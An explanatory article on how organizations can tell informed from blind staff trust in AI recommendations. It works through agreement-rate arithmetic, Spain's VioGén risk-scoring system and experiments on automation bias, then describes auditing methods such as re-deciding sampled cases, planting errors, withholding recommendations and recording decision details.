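# Informed trust and blind trust in AI recommendations inside organizations

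## What informed trust and blind trust mean

Informed trust and blind trust are two ways people at work come to follow an AI system's output. A credit officer might see a proposed loan decision, a benefits clerk a flag on a claim, or a doctor a suggested diagnosis, but a person still makes the final decision. That person's trust is blind if they accept the output without evidence that they should. It is informed if they rely on the system to the extent, and in the kinds of cases, that reviewed results support.

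The difference matters because organizations often have a person review the system's recommendations as a safeguard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes. If people accept output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person approves the result.

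### The terms

A recommendation is a decision, score, draft or action that an AI proposes and a person may accept or change. Acceptance means following the recommendation, whether or not the person checked it. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, wholly or in part. For example, a credit officer who approves a loan for half the proposed amount has overridden the recommendation. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that staff saw.

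*Trust in Automation* (John Lee and Katrina See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. A clerk may accept a recommendation she distrusts because she has no time to work out an alternative. Her colleague may trust the system completely and still redo its work because the rules require it. An employer who sees only which recommendations employees accept cannot tell whether they trust the system.

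Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and it is specific if it applies to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole. If a system reads typed invoices almost perfectly and handwritten ones badly, a user whose trust matches its average accuracy will trust it too little with typed invoices and too much with handwritten ones.

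People's trust in a system can match its trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. One way to test for this is to make the system better or worse and see whether people's trust changes. If a team trusts a good system because the salesman was persuasive, and would have trusted a bad one just as much, its trust is calibrated but not warranted.

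"Informed trust" is a practical label, not an established research term. It is close to warranted trust, but it also requires a set of reviewed results, sorted by kind of case, that staff can consult as evidence. Trust can be informed without anyone checking every recommendation. If a clerk knows that a review of two thousand similar cases found hardly any errors, she has evidence for accepting the next recommendation without opening the file. Reading the whole file may give her no evidence that the recommendation is right if nothing in it could have exposed a mistake.

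Researchers use a stricter term, appropriate reliance, which means accepting each correct recommendation and overriding each wrong one. Informed trust does not guarantee this. If a system errs once in two hundred cases of a given kind and nothing distinguishes the wrong recommendation, a well-informed person will accept it along with the rest.

People can rely on AI recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of doing one's own checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to choose it afterwards, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The same workforce can show both tendencies, accepting some wrong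 recommendations and rejecting some right ones.

### Two organizations with the same agreement rate

The most readily available measure for organizations is agreement, the share of recommendations that staff accepted. It is a very weak indicator of whether staff's trust is informed or blind.

Suppose two organizations, A and B, each receive 10,000 yes/no recommendations, of which 800 are wrong, and the staff of each override 500 of the 10,000. Because the answers are yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects an error and overriding a right one creates an error.

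| | Organization A | Organization B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 200 | 450 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 600 | 350 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 8,900 | 9,150 |
| Final errors | 900 | 400 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |

The system alone would have made 800 errors. B's staff reduce that number to 400, while A's staff raise it to 900. A manager can't see this difference in the agreement rate, which is 95% in both places.

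The arithmetic is general. Write W for the number of wrong recommendations, c for the overrides that correct one, and h for the overrides that spoil a right one. Then:

final errors = W − c + h

With 800 wrong recommendations (W) and 500 overrides, of which c are correct, the number of final errors is 1,300 − 2c. A 95% agreement rate is therefore compatible with anything from 300 final errors, if every override corrects a wrong recommendation, to 1,300, if none does. If half the overrides (250) are correct, there are 800 final errors, the same number as if staff had accepted every recommendation.

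A's staff are five times better than chance at finding errors. Of the 500 recommendations they overrode, 200 were wrong, whereas a random 500 would have included about 40 wrong ones. A would still make fewer mistakes if nobody overrode anything, because the other 300 recommendations were right. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more than eleven to one, so even people with a fairly good sense for errors will override many sound recommendations. The more accurate the system, the harder it is to improve on it by overriding it. This illustrates the EDPS's warning that combinations of human and machine are not automatically better than either part.

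Agreement does support one inference when the error rate is also known. Five hundred overrides cannot cover 800 errors, so at least 300 wrong recommendations must have gone through in each organization. That is a floor and nothing more. (The example also treats all errors as equally bad, which in most real work they aren't.)

The complete table shows whether overrides helped, but not whether trust is blind. B's good result might come from a staff who know where the system fails, or from one experienced reviewer who catches nearly every error while the others accept recommendations without checking them. A's 600 accepted errors look like automation bias and its 300 spoiled recommendations look like algorithm aversion, but some of the accepted errors may have been impossible to detect from the file. To learn why people accepted recommendations, an organization has to look at what they knew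 and did at the time.

### VioGén: a score that police almost always accepted

Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for domestic violence will attack the same woman again. Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, describes how the system worked in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). An officer interviewed the woman and marked 35 indicators as present or not present. The software gave each indicator a weight, added up the weights and converted the total into one of five risk levels: not appreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. The level determined how much police protection she got. The system didn't use machine learning, but an officer looking at the score was in the same position as anyone else with a recommendation on the screen.

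Police had carried out more than 7.1 million risk assessments covering over 831,500 women by January 2025, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

Discussions of VioGén often start with the finding that officers keep the software's score in 95% of cases. The EDPS attributes this finding to the external audit by Eticas, but Eticas didn't measure the rate itself. It cites a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona, which predates the 2019 version of the form that Eticas examined. Ten years after the thesis, Spanish officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation also appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Perhaps the rate held for a decade, or perhaps people kept repeating the old figure. Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of *officers* left the score unchanged,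 which is a different claim, because a few officers could be responsible for nearly all the changes.

Eticas took its measurements from outside the system because the ministry never granted its request for the original data. From a public judicial record of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners, it selected the 126 cases, between 2009 and 2019 and in the regions that use VioGén, in which the woman had already gone to the police. In 71 of those cases the woman had no protection order, and Eticas counted these as cases that the system had missed. That step is shaky because the details Eticas lists for each homicide do not include a VioGén score, and Eticas acknowledges that the data reflect the judge's decision as well as the algorithm's effect. Eticas also interviewed 31 women, reached through a survivors' foundation, and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80% of the women described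 problems with the questionnaire, and 35% had not learned what score they received. Eticas does not claim that this small sample represents all the women in the system.

None of this shows whether officers check a score before keeping it. Eticas still concluded that VioGén is "in practice, an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". That may well be true, but the 95% figure isn't enough to show it, as A and B illustrate. Officers who thoroughly knew the score's strengths and weaknesses might also keep it 95% of the time if it were usually right.

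In passing, Eticas cites better evidence of blind trust, a 2020 observation by Estévez Mendoza that officers relied more heavily on the automated score when the pandemic increased their workload. A heavier workload doesn't make a score more accurate, so if acceptance rises with workload, something other than evidence is driving it. Eticas has no data of its own on this. It does report that only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers involved in VioGén specialize in gender violence, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* relays critics' complaint that some of the others "blindly rely" on the result. The same article says the software performs reasonably well and finds almost nobody who thinks Spain would be better off without it.

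Outcomes gave officers some reason to accept VioGén's scores and some reason to doubt them. Interior Ministry figures in The Star show that about 8% of women at the lowest level and 14% of women at low risk reported further harm. Unlike the 800 wrong recommendations above, these cases are not necessarily errors, because a low score means that further harm is unlikely, not impossible. The homicides are harder to discount. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the victims had scored at one of the two lowest levels. However, those levels also held about 87% of active cases in 2021, according to monthly statistics that Eticas reproduces. The remaining cases, roughly an eighth of the total, were at medium risk or above and accounted for over two fifths of the reviewed deaths. The comparison is crude because the deaths come from many different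 years, but it suggests that the scores carry real information, even though more than half of the women killed had scored at the two lowest levels. Officers with informed trust would know this and have some idea which low scores to doubt.

The design limited what officers could do with such knowledge. Eticas reports that they could raise the risk score but never lower it. Yet the legal scholar del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and the officers, without further inquiry, lowered the rating to "not appreciated". Both accounts can be true only if the rule had changed since the officers assessed her, or if officers could get round it. Either way, the officers made things worse by departing from the algorithm's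 recommendation, which shows that human judgment does not always correct an algorithm's errors.

The EDPS draws a more careful conclusion from the 95% agreement rate than Eticas does. It writes that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, while also raising doubts about whether officers exercise independent judgment. It recommends that auditors examine how far operators accept output uncritically. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, it proposes a presumption of automation, under which the organization should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build effective oversight on that basis. The EDPS offers this as practical guidance, not as legal interpretation. The presumption seems a sensible response to an ambiguous number because it puts the burden on the organization to show that its people are checking.

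Spain has since replaced the system with VioGén-2, which went into operation in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). A new police protocol took effect at the end of June 2025. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that under the new version the software can no longer classify a woman as facing no risk, and that police must enter more information about her, which officials expect to improve the predictions. The protocol also sets explicit criteria for "supervised" cases, which go through a period of special follow-up before police stop monitoring them.

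The distribution of scores has barely changed. In November 2024, about 85% of active cases were rated at little risk. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) lists 104,770 active cases on 31 October 2025, of which 89,006, again 85%, were at the new lowest level, "low". Most of the women whom the old software would have rated lowest are presumably now rated "low". The ministry's tables count cases by level and province but don't separate levels changed by an officer from those set by the software, so the 95% figure applies only to the old system. In March 2026, the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2026), still described the application as a basic instrument for assessing the risk of new assaults and grading the police response.

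### What override review is meant to achieve

Override review means regularly examining overrides to learn whether they were right and what caused them. If officers using VioGén changed 5% of scores across all 7.1 million assessments, they produced about 350,000 overrides to review, and in many of those cases later events would at least hint at whether the officer was right. The review aims to find faults in the system, information that people have and the system lacks, and overrides that do harm. It also aims to give users evidence on which to base their trust.

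Faults in the system show up as patterns across cases. Lawyers and women told Eticas that the VioGén form gives too little weight to psychological violence. Their complaint would become grounds for changing the weights if officers kept raising scores in cases of stalking and threats, and the women in those cases kept suffering new assaults.

Sometimes the software weights its inputs well, but the person using it has information it never received. One woman had an anxiety attack during the questionnaire and went to hospital. Another remembered it as a "cloudy moment" of absurd questions and mistaken answers. The officer in the room can see that such answers are unreliable, but the software receives 35 marked answers with no sign of the problem. An organization that discovers this can start to collect the missing information or leave such cases to people.

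Harmful overrides are easy to overlook because an override looks like diligence. Many offices would take A's 300 spoiled recommendations as proof that staff were paying attention. The woman in the 2020 judgment would have had a higher recorded risk if the officers had left the score alone. A review that counts every override as a caught error will miss these cases and keep encouraging them.

The remaining aim turns a review into informed trust, because people can't adjust how much they rely on the scores if only the auditors see the results. An officer deciding whether to keep a "low" score would want to know how often women at that level suffer further harm, in what kinds of cases, and how the levels were set. Eticas reports that when the developers set the cut-off points for an earlier version of the form, one criterion was that the number of cases at each level should be proportionate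 to the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore partly reflected how much protection the police could provide, and an officer who treated it purely as a measure of danger was trusting it for the wrong reason.

Overrides are only the cases in which somebody disagreed. People accepted 600 wrong recommendations in A and 350 in B. To find those, an organization has to examine accepted recommendations too, or test whether its people would notice an error.

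## Testing whether people check what they accept

Organization A's 600 accepted errors are scattered among 9,500 acceptances that nobody had a reason to reopen, and none of them appear in its override log. To find blind trust, an organization therefore has to check the recommendations its staff accepted.

Testing whether people check the AI recommendations they accept is easier for researchers than for employers, because researchers can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong. Several teams have recently measured how often people catch such errors, and an organization can adapt their methods to test its own staff.

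### Experiments with wrong recommendations

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants were asked to solve seven reasoning puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly and a right answer that takes more thought. Most could consult a chatbot next to the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short rationale either way. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

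In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Both figures exclude the nearly half of puzzles for which people never opened the chat. With those included, participants adopted the wrong answer in about 42% of the cases where the chatbot would give one if consulted. Some of them would probably have reached it anyway, because people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong.

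Accuracy is a fairer measure of the chatbot's influence. Participants without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using AI advice that was almost always wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because language models tend to get these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In an experiment with 812 people, those with no access to AI and no money at stake answered 28% of questions correctly, with average confidence of 29.6. Access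 to AI cut correct answers to 10% and raised confidence to 75.9.

Advice also nearly stopped people from declining to answer. In another of the experiments, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much office software. People without advice declined 35% of the questions when no money was at stake, and people who saw advice declined 1%. The office equivalent of declining is asking for another document or passing the case to a specialist. If a recommendation on the screen makes people do this less, an override log won't record it. The film questions are an extreme case, though, because participants had little except their own memory to check the advice against.

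Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, used a task closer to ordinary work. They gave 528 people sets of five résumés and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had similarly good work histories. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which the researchers signalled through names and memberships. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendation favoured White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates.

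People who disliked the AI's recommendations were still partly swayed by them. When the AI favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they saw no recommendation. John Lee and Katrina See described this gap between trust and reliance.

It is harder to tell how carefully participants read. Wilson and colleagues discarded every trial in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, but this is a weak test of attention. Someone who took both recommended candidates and picked the third at random would have passed two times out of three.

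*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 184 people, mostly students, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each pupil, participants saw nine facts and a recommended prediction, which they could submit or change. They changed 63% of the recommendations, but their predictions missed by 18.0 percentile points on average, against 17.4 for a group that had to submit the recommendations unchanged.

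The participants also adjusted recommendations with large errors slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and they made smaller adjustments to them. This difference may only mean that nothing in the nine facts pointed to the large errors, but it is still a concern for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch the worst recommendations. The experiment also shows that a high override rate doesn't prove that people are checking effectively.

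People may also notice an error but accept it because overriding takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from company reports. Workers who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An employer whose staff can accept with one click but must fill in a form to override would probably see a similar effect, so some staff who accept an error may have noticed it.

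### What these experiments leave open about paid professionals

Shaw and Nave's findings may be important for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says, but they come from short, unfamiliar tasks. The participants had no client, no professional reputation at stake and no history with the system. They also saw far more errors than most employees do. About half of the chatbot's puzzle answers were wrong, compared with 8% of the recommendations in organizations A and B.

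These differences could lead to more checking or less. A professional who may have to answer for a bad decision has more reason to check than somebody solving puzzles for a small payment, but someone who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one. Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts might have relied on the recommendations less than the students in their study did, but do not assume this would have improved the predictions.

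Some training in a subject does not seem to be enough to protect people from misleading AI explanations. In a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that such explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Experienced doctors have much more training, so the result may not apply to them.

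The best evidence here about working professionals suggests that they do not simply follow a model's score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment inside the admissions process of a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scoring scale. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

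The officers were evidently not copying the score, but the experiment does not show that they used it well, because officers who never looked at it would have produced the same result. The score was also only a rough signal to help them direct their attention, whereas a recommendation proposes what to do. Lee and colleagues also cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues that comes closer to showing informed trust. Workers at a child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow the displayed risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

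These results vary too much for an employer to apply any of the figures to its own staff. For example, the 79.8% from the puzzles doesn't estimate how often loan officers accept bad recommendations. An organization has to test its own staff to find that out. It can have someone decide a sample of accepted cases again, plant errors, withhold recommendations or measure review times. These methods all follow the logic of the experiments, but none of the experiments tried them as a routine programme in a workplace.

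### Re-deciding a random sample of acceptances

The most direct test is to pick accepted recommendations at random and give the case files to a second qualified person, who decides each case without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. When the two decisions differ, a third person determines which was right, ideally without knowing who made which.

Hiding the recommendation from the second person is essential, because otherwise it could influence them just as it could the first. Experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggest that whether people judge a case before or after seeing the AI's assessment can make a large difference.

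A 10% sample of A's 9,500 acceptances contains 950 cases, of which about 60 should be errors. A 10% sample of B's acceptances should contain about 35 errors. The counts will vary by chance, but A's will usually fall between 46 and 74 and B's between 24 and 46, so the samples would almost always show more errors getting through in A. A 1% sample would be of little use because it should contain only about six errors in A and three or four in B, and about one time in four B's sample would contain at least as many errors as A's.

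Multiplying the sample result by ten gives an estimate of all accepted errors. If the organization has also reviewed its overrides, it can then work out the share of wrong recommendations that staff caught:

catch rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations

A's staff caught 200 out of 800 (25%), and B's caught 450 out of 800 (56%). Neither organization could calculate these rates from its override log alone.

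The test mainly takes skilled people's time. At 20 minutes a case, 950 cases would take one person about eight weeks, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. An organization could reduce the work by sampling more heavily where errors do the most damage, as long as it gives those cases less weight when it estimates the total.

Skipping the third person would save time but could badly distort the result. Suppose the second person gets 5% of cases wrong at random. In A's sample, they would disagree with about 57 of the 60 accepted errors and about 45 of the 890 sound acceptances, for a total of 102 disagreements. The same calculation for B gives 79. An organization that counted every disagreement as an accepted error would overstate the problem in both places and make A and B look more alike than they are.

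The test can also miss errors. If the file is misleading or incomplete, the second person may make the same mistake as the first, and the two decisions will match. The sample will then show too few accepted errors, and the estimated catch rate will be too high. This is a particular problem when the original decision depended on a meeting. For example, someone re-deciding a VioGén assessment from the 35 marked answers could not see that the woman had been too distressed to answer reliably.

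Bias is hard to spot in individual decisions. In the résumé experiment, any three of the four qualified candidates were a defensible choice, so a second reader could not have called any one decision wrong. The bias would show only in the totals, if the second readers chose candidates of each race about equally often and the original decisions heavily favored one race. An organization should therefore compare the overall patterns of the two sets of decisions as well as count the errors.

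If the check finds an error, somebody may have lost a loan or a benefit because of it, and it would be hard to justify recording the mistake but leaving the decision in place. Before it draws the sample, the organization needs to decide who will reopen such cases. It could instead have the sampled cases decided again before the original decisions take effect, which would spare people the harm but make them wait longer.

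Even an accurate sample measures the errors that got through, not how often people failed to check. Most of A's 8,900 sound acceptances might have come from people who never opened the file, and re-deciding those cases would not reveal this because the recommendations were right.

### Planting errors

An organization can also plant errors to test whether people check recommendations. It takes an ordinary case, attaches a recommendation it knows to be wrong, and records whether the person overrides it. Unlike re-deciding a sample of cases, this test doesn't depend on the system making a mistake that somebody can later identify.

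Suppose staff override 15 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%, so 50 planted errors are enough to show that staff miss most errors of this kind. That could also be enough to distinguish a workforce like A's, which catches 25% of errors, from one like B's, which catches 56%, provided the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

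Fifty planted errors are too few to judge whether training has worked. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%, the organization would need about 160 planted errors before the training and another 160 after it. Fifty are also too few to grade individuals. If 25 people see two planted errors each, someone with a typical 30% catch rate will miss both about half the time.

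To interpret the catch rate, an organization also needs to know how often staff override sound recommendations, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart than the 20.2% alone suggests. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed recommendations with large errors slightly less often than other recommendations, so they could not pick out the large errors at all.

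The result depends heavily on which errors the organization plants. If a recommendation puts an applicant's income at ten times the figure on her payslip, anyone who opens the file can see the mistake. A real system's errors are often plausible, and staff cannot detect some of them from the file. The most realistic planted errors are probably wrong recommendations that earlier reviews uncovered, reused with disguised versions of the same cases. Even then, staff may recognize a case, or may check more carefully because they know that some errors are planted. More careful checking is welcome, but it means the test no longer measures what people do on an ordinary day.

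When a system is very accurate, planted errors can change the job of checking it by making errors much more common. Fifty planted errors add little to the 800 wrong recommendations already in A, but they would double the number staff encountered if the system made only 50 errors in 10,000 cases.

Planting errors in a live system raises a serious ethical problem, because staff with a 30% catch rate will accept 35 of the 50 errors, and each could mean a refused loan or a missed diagnosis. Lee and colleagues considered it impermissible to knowingly show admissions officers less favourable scores, because this would disadvantage real applicants. They instead chose at random between two equally accurate models, so that nobody received a score from a model known to be worse. An organization can copy this design to learn how far recommendations sway its staff, but not whether staff catch errors,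 since nobody knows which of the two scores is right.

Planting errors is safest in closed or invented cases. If an organization uses live cases, it needs a reliable way to stop every affected decision before it takes effect, and building one is likely to be the largest cost of the test. Secret testing can damage trust between staff and management. It seems fairer to tell staff that planted errors will appear, without saying when, and to promise that nobody will be disciplined over the results.

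Planting errors may also help train people, because the organization can tell them immediately whether they caught one. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants who were paid for each right answer and given immediate feedback overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither. They also followed more of its correct advice, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

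The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Money had mixed results in other studies. Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from bonuses. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people for right answers and charged them for wrong ones, accuracy with AI advice rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 28% that people achieved with neither advice nor payment. Feedback looks more promising, but no experiment described here tested it separately.

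### Withholding the recommendation

An organization can also find out what its people would decide without the system by hiding the system's recommendations from them in a random share of cases. The organization later establishes the right answers and compares how often people are wrong alone, how often the system is wrong alone, and how often people are wrong when they use the system.

Suppose A's staff would get 12% of cases wrong without the system, and their mistakes would be unrelated to the system's. They would then make 1,200 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with the 900 they make when they see its recommendations. The system prevents 300 errors, so it looks like a success.

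That figure hides a larger gain and a substantial loss:

| | Wrong decisions without the system | Wrong decisions with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the recommendation was right (9,200) | 1,104 | 300 | 804 fewer |
| Cases where the recommendation was wrong (800) | 96 | 600 | 504 more |
| All cases | 1,200 | 900 | 300 fewer |

In the 800 cases where the recommendation was wrong, A's staff would have decided 704 correctly on their own. With the recommendations in view, they decided only 200 correctly. The difference of 504 is probably the closest any of these tests can come to measuring blind trust directly, because it counts errors that people made despite being able to avoid them. The difference is likely to be smaller in practice, since cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too.

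An organization could see this by withholding only 500 recommendations. About 40 of them would be wrong, and staff would decide about 35 of those cases correctly. Even in a sample of 40, that rate of about 88% is clearly different from the 25% that A's staff catch when they can see the recommendation.

Withholding 500 recommendations in A would lead to about 15 more wrong decisions than usual. In B, where staff get only 4% of decisions wrong with the system, it would lead to about 40 more, assuming they would also get 12% wrong on their own. The test therefore does the most harm where people and the system work best together. Where a single error could be fatal, it should be run in a simulation or on closed cases. Some courts have nevertheless accepted a version of the test. Lee and colleagues describe one such randomized trial, by Imai and colleagues, in which giving judges a pretrial risk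 assessment had little overall effect on their decisions.

A gentler version shows everyone the recommendation, but only after they have recorded their own decision. The organization then looks for people who were right at first but switched to a wrong recommendation. Nobody has to finish a case without help, so the risk to the people affected is much lower. But recording a decision first changes the behaviour being measured, because people have then already read the file and have something to compare the recommendation with, which may not be true on a normal working day. The organization is therefore likely to find less blind trust than it has.

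Both versions also take up staff time, and people who have worked with a system for years may be out of practice at working without it. Their unaided results would then be worse than those of staff before the system was introduced, and the system would appear to add more than it does.

### Measuring review times

Review time is the easiest measure to collect because most systems already record when somebody opens a case and when they decide it. The time may be too short for the person to have checked the recommendation, but a longer time doesn't prove that they did.

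Suppose a clerk decides 120 cases in a seven-hour day, and reading a file properly takes ten minutes. She could have read at most 42 files in that time, so she decided at least 78 cases without reading the whole file. The organization can make this calculation without tracking her mouse or keyboard. It needs only her daily total and a realistic reading time, which it can get by timing a few experienced people as they work through some files.

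Past reviews may have given her good reason to accept some recommendations quickly, so such a result does not prove that her trust was blind. The organization would have to look at which 78 cases she hurried through. If she spent just as little time on the kinds of cases where the system often fails, she was probably not using the evidence.

Long review times are even harder to interpret. The clerk may have left a file open while she answered the phone, or she may have read it thoroughly and still deferred to the recommendation. The résumé experiment allowed roughly a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match real screening, and the recommendations still had a strong effect.

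Time pressure seems to have little effect on how often people follow a chatbot's wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the share that people solved without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. But time pressure did make their overrides less accurate. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time. In another 13.8% of cases, they replaced it with a different wrong answer. Giving employees more time may therefore improve their overrides without making them much more frequent.

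The ethical problem with timing reviews is surveillance, especially if managers use the times to rank people. Ranking would also make the times unreliable, because staff who know that a ten-minute review looks better than a four-minute one can leave the file open for another six minutes. Team-level figures are less intrusive and give people less reason to do this.

Review times are most useful when combined with re-decided acceptances. An organization that has already found about 60 errors in a sample of 950 can divide the sample into faster and slower reviews with little extra work. If 45 of the errors were in the faster half, that would be a good reason to slow people down. If each half contained about 30, longer reviews might not be helping. But people tend to spend longer on difficult cases, so an equal split could also mean that the extra time had reduced the error rate on hard cases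 to that on easy ones. To distinguish between these explanations, the organization would have to compare fast and slow reviews of similar files.

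## What to record at each decision

To have a second person decide a case again, or to compare fast and slow reviews of similar files, an organization has to know what the first person saw and when. It can rarely reconstruct this a year later, so it has to save the details as people decide. An invented record of one loan decision, from 14 March 2025, shows the minimum worth keeping:

| Field | Entry | What it makes possible later |
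|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and version | Refuse loan of €12,000; model 3.2, screen layout 7 | Tracing errors to a particular version |
| Inputs shown | Income of €1,900 a month, debts of €4,300, six months of bank statements | Deciding the case again from the same file |
| Judgement before seeing the recommendation | Approve €12,000, locked at 10:04 | Seeing whether the officer changed her mind |
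| Recommendation displayed | 10:05 | Confirming that her judgement came first |
| Final decision | Approve €8,000 | Measuring how far she departed from the recommendation |
| Reason | Code: "information the system lacked". Text: "New job since 1 March at €2,600 a month, contract in file" | Grouping overrides by cause and checking the claim |
| Promised action | Confirm job after probation, due 1 September; done 3 September | Finding out whether she followed up |
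| Time taken | 19 minutes | Spotting decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file |
| Outcome | No missed payments by 14 March 2026 | Judging the override |

The office should save a copy of the inputs rather than a link to them, because the link will later open an updated file. It should also set a date for someone to look up the outcome. If a loan officer refuses a loan, nobody can learn whether the applicant would have repaid it, so she should enter "unknown" for the outcome instead of leaving the field blank.

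Records of a decision can leave out what the person did next. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied overrides of drug-interaction alerts, which warn prescribers that two medicines may be dangerous together. The data they downloaded listed the patient, the medicines, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the reason for each override. To find out what the prescribers did after overriding the alerts, a pharmacist had to review the medical records for 338 overrides.

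### Coded reasons and free text

A reason can be a code from a list or a few words the person types. Codes are easier to count, but the counts depend heavily on which codes the list includes.

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected a year of drug interaction alerts from ten US sites (*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, 2019). Prescribers overrode 2.8 million of 3.1 million alerts (91%) and gave a coded reason for about 2 million of those overrides. Each site offered between 3 and 100 reasons, and the ten sites together offered 177 distinct ones. Half of these had nothing to do with drug interactions. At some sites, a prescriber could override a drug interaction alert with the reason "patient is NOT pregnant", typically because the site used one list for every kind of medication alert.

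Three categories covered 78% of the overrides that had a reason: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. That figure depends on the reasons each site listed, so it doesn't show that a list of three would be enough. One site supplied two thirds of the data, so the 78% largely reflects what its prescribers picked from a list of 16. Only five sites offered any reason in the most common category, so prescribers at the other sites couldn't choose one.

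Wright and colleagues suspect that people faced with a long list of reasons pick one at random or skip the question, and the site with 100 reasons did get answers for only 12% of overrides. But a short list is evidently not enough. Two sites offered just three reasons each and made answering optional, and one got answers for 82% of overrides and the other for 8%.

Codes can also fail to explain a decision. At two Saudi hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which records that a doctor agreed to the override but not why. Staff typed a comment for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and about two thirds of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

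A meaningful written comment can be far more useful than a code. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, quote doctors who overrode a blood-pressure alert with comments like "home BP excellent" and "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease). A reviewer can check both claims, and the second may point to a fault in the system. But a comment may be unclear to anyone except its writer. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note that pharmacists often find prescribers' override reasons ambiguous. Comments also create a privacy problem. Wright and colleagues did not collect them because their earlier work had found patient information, and sometimes passwords, in such text.

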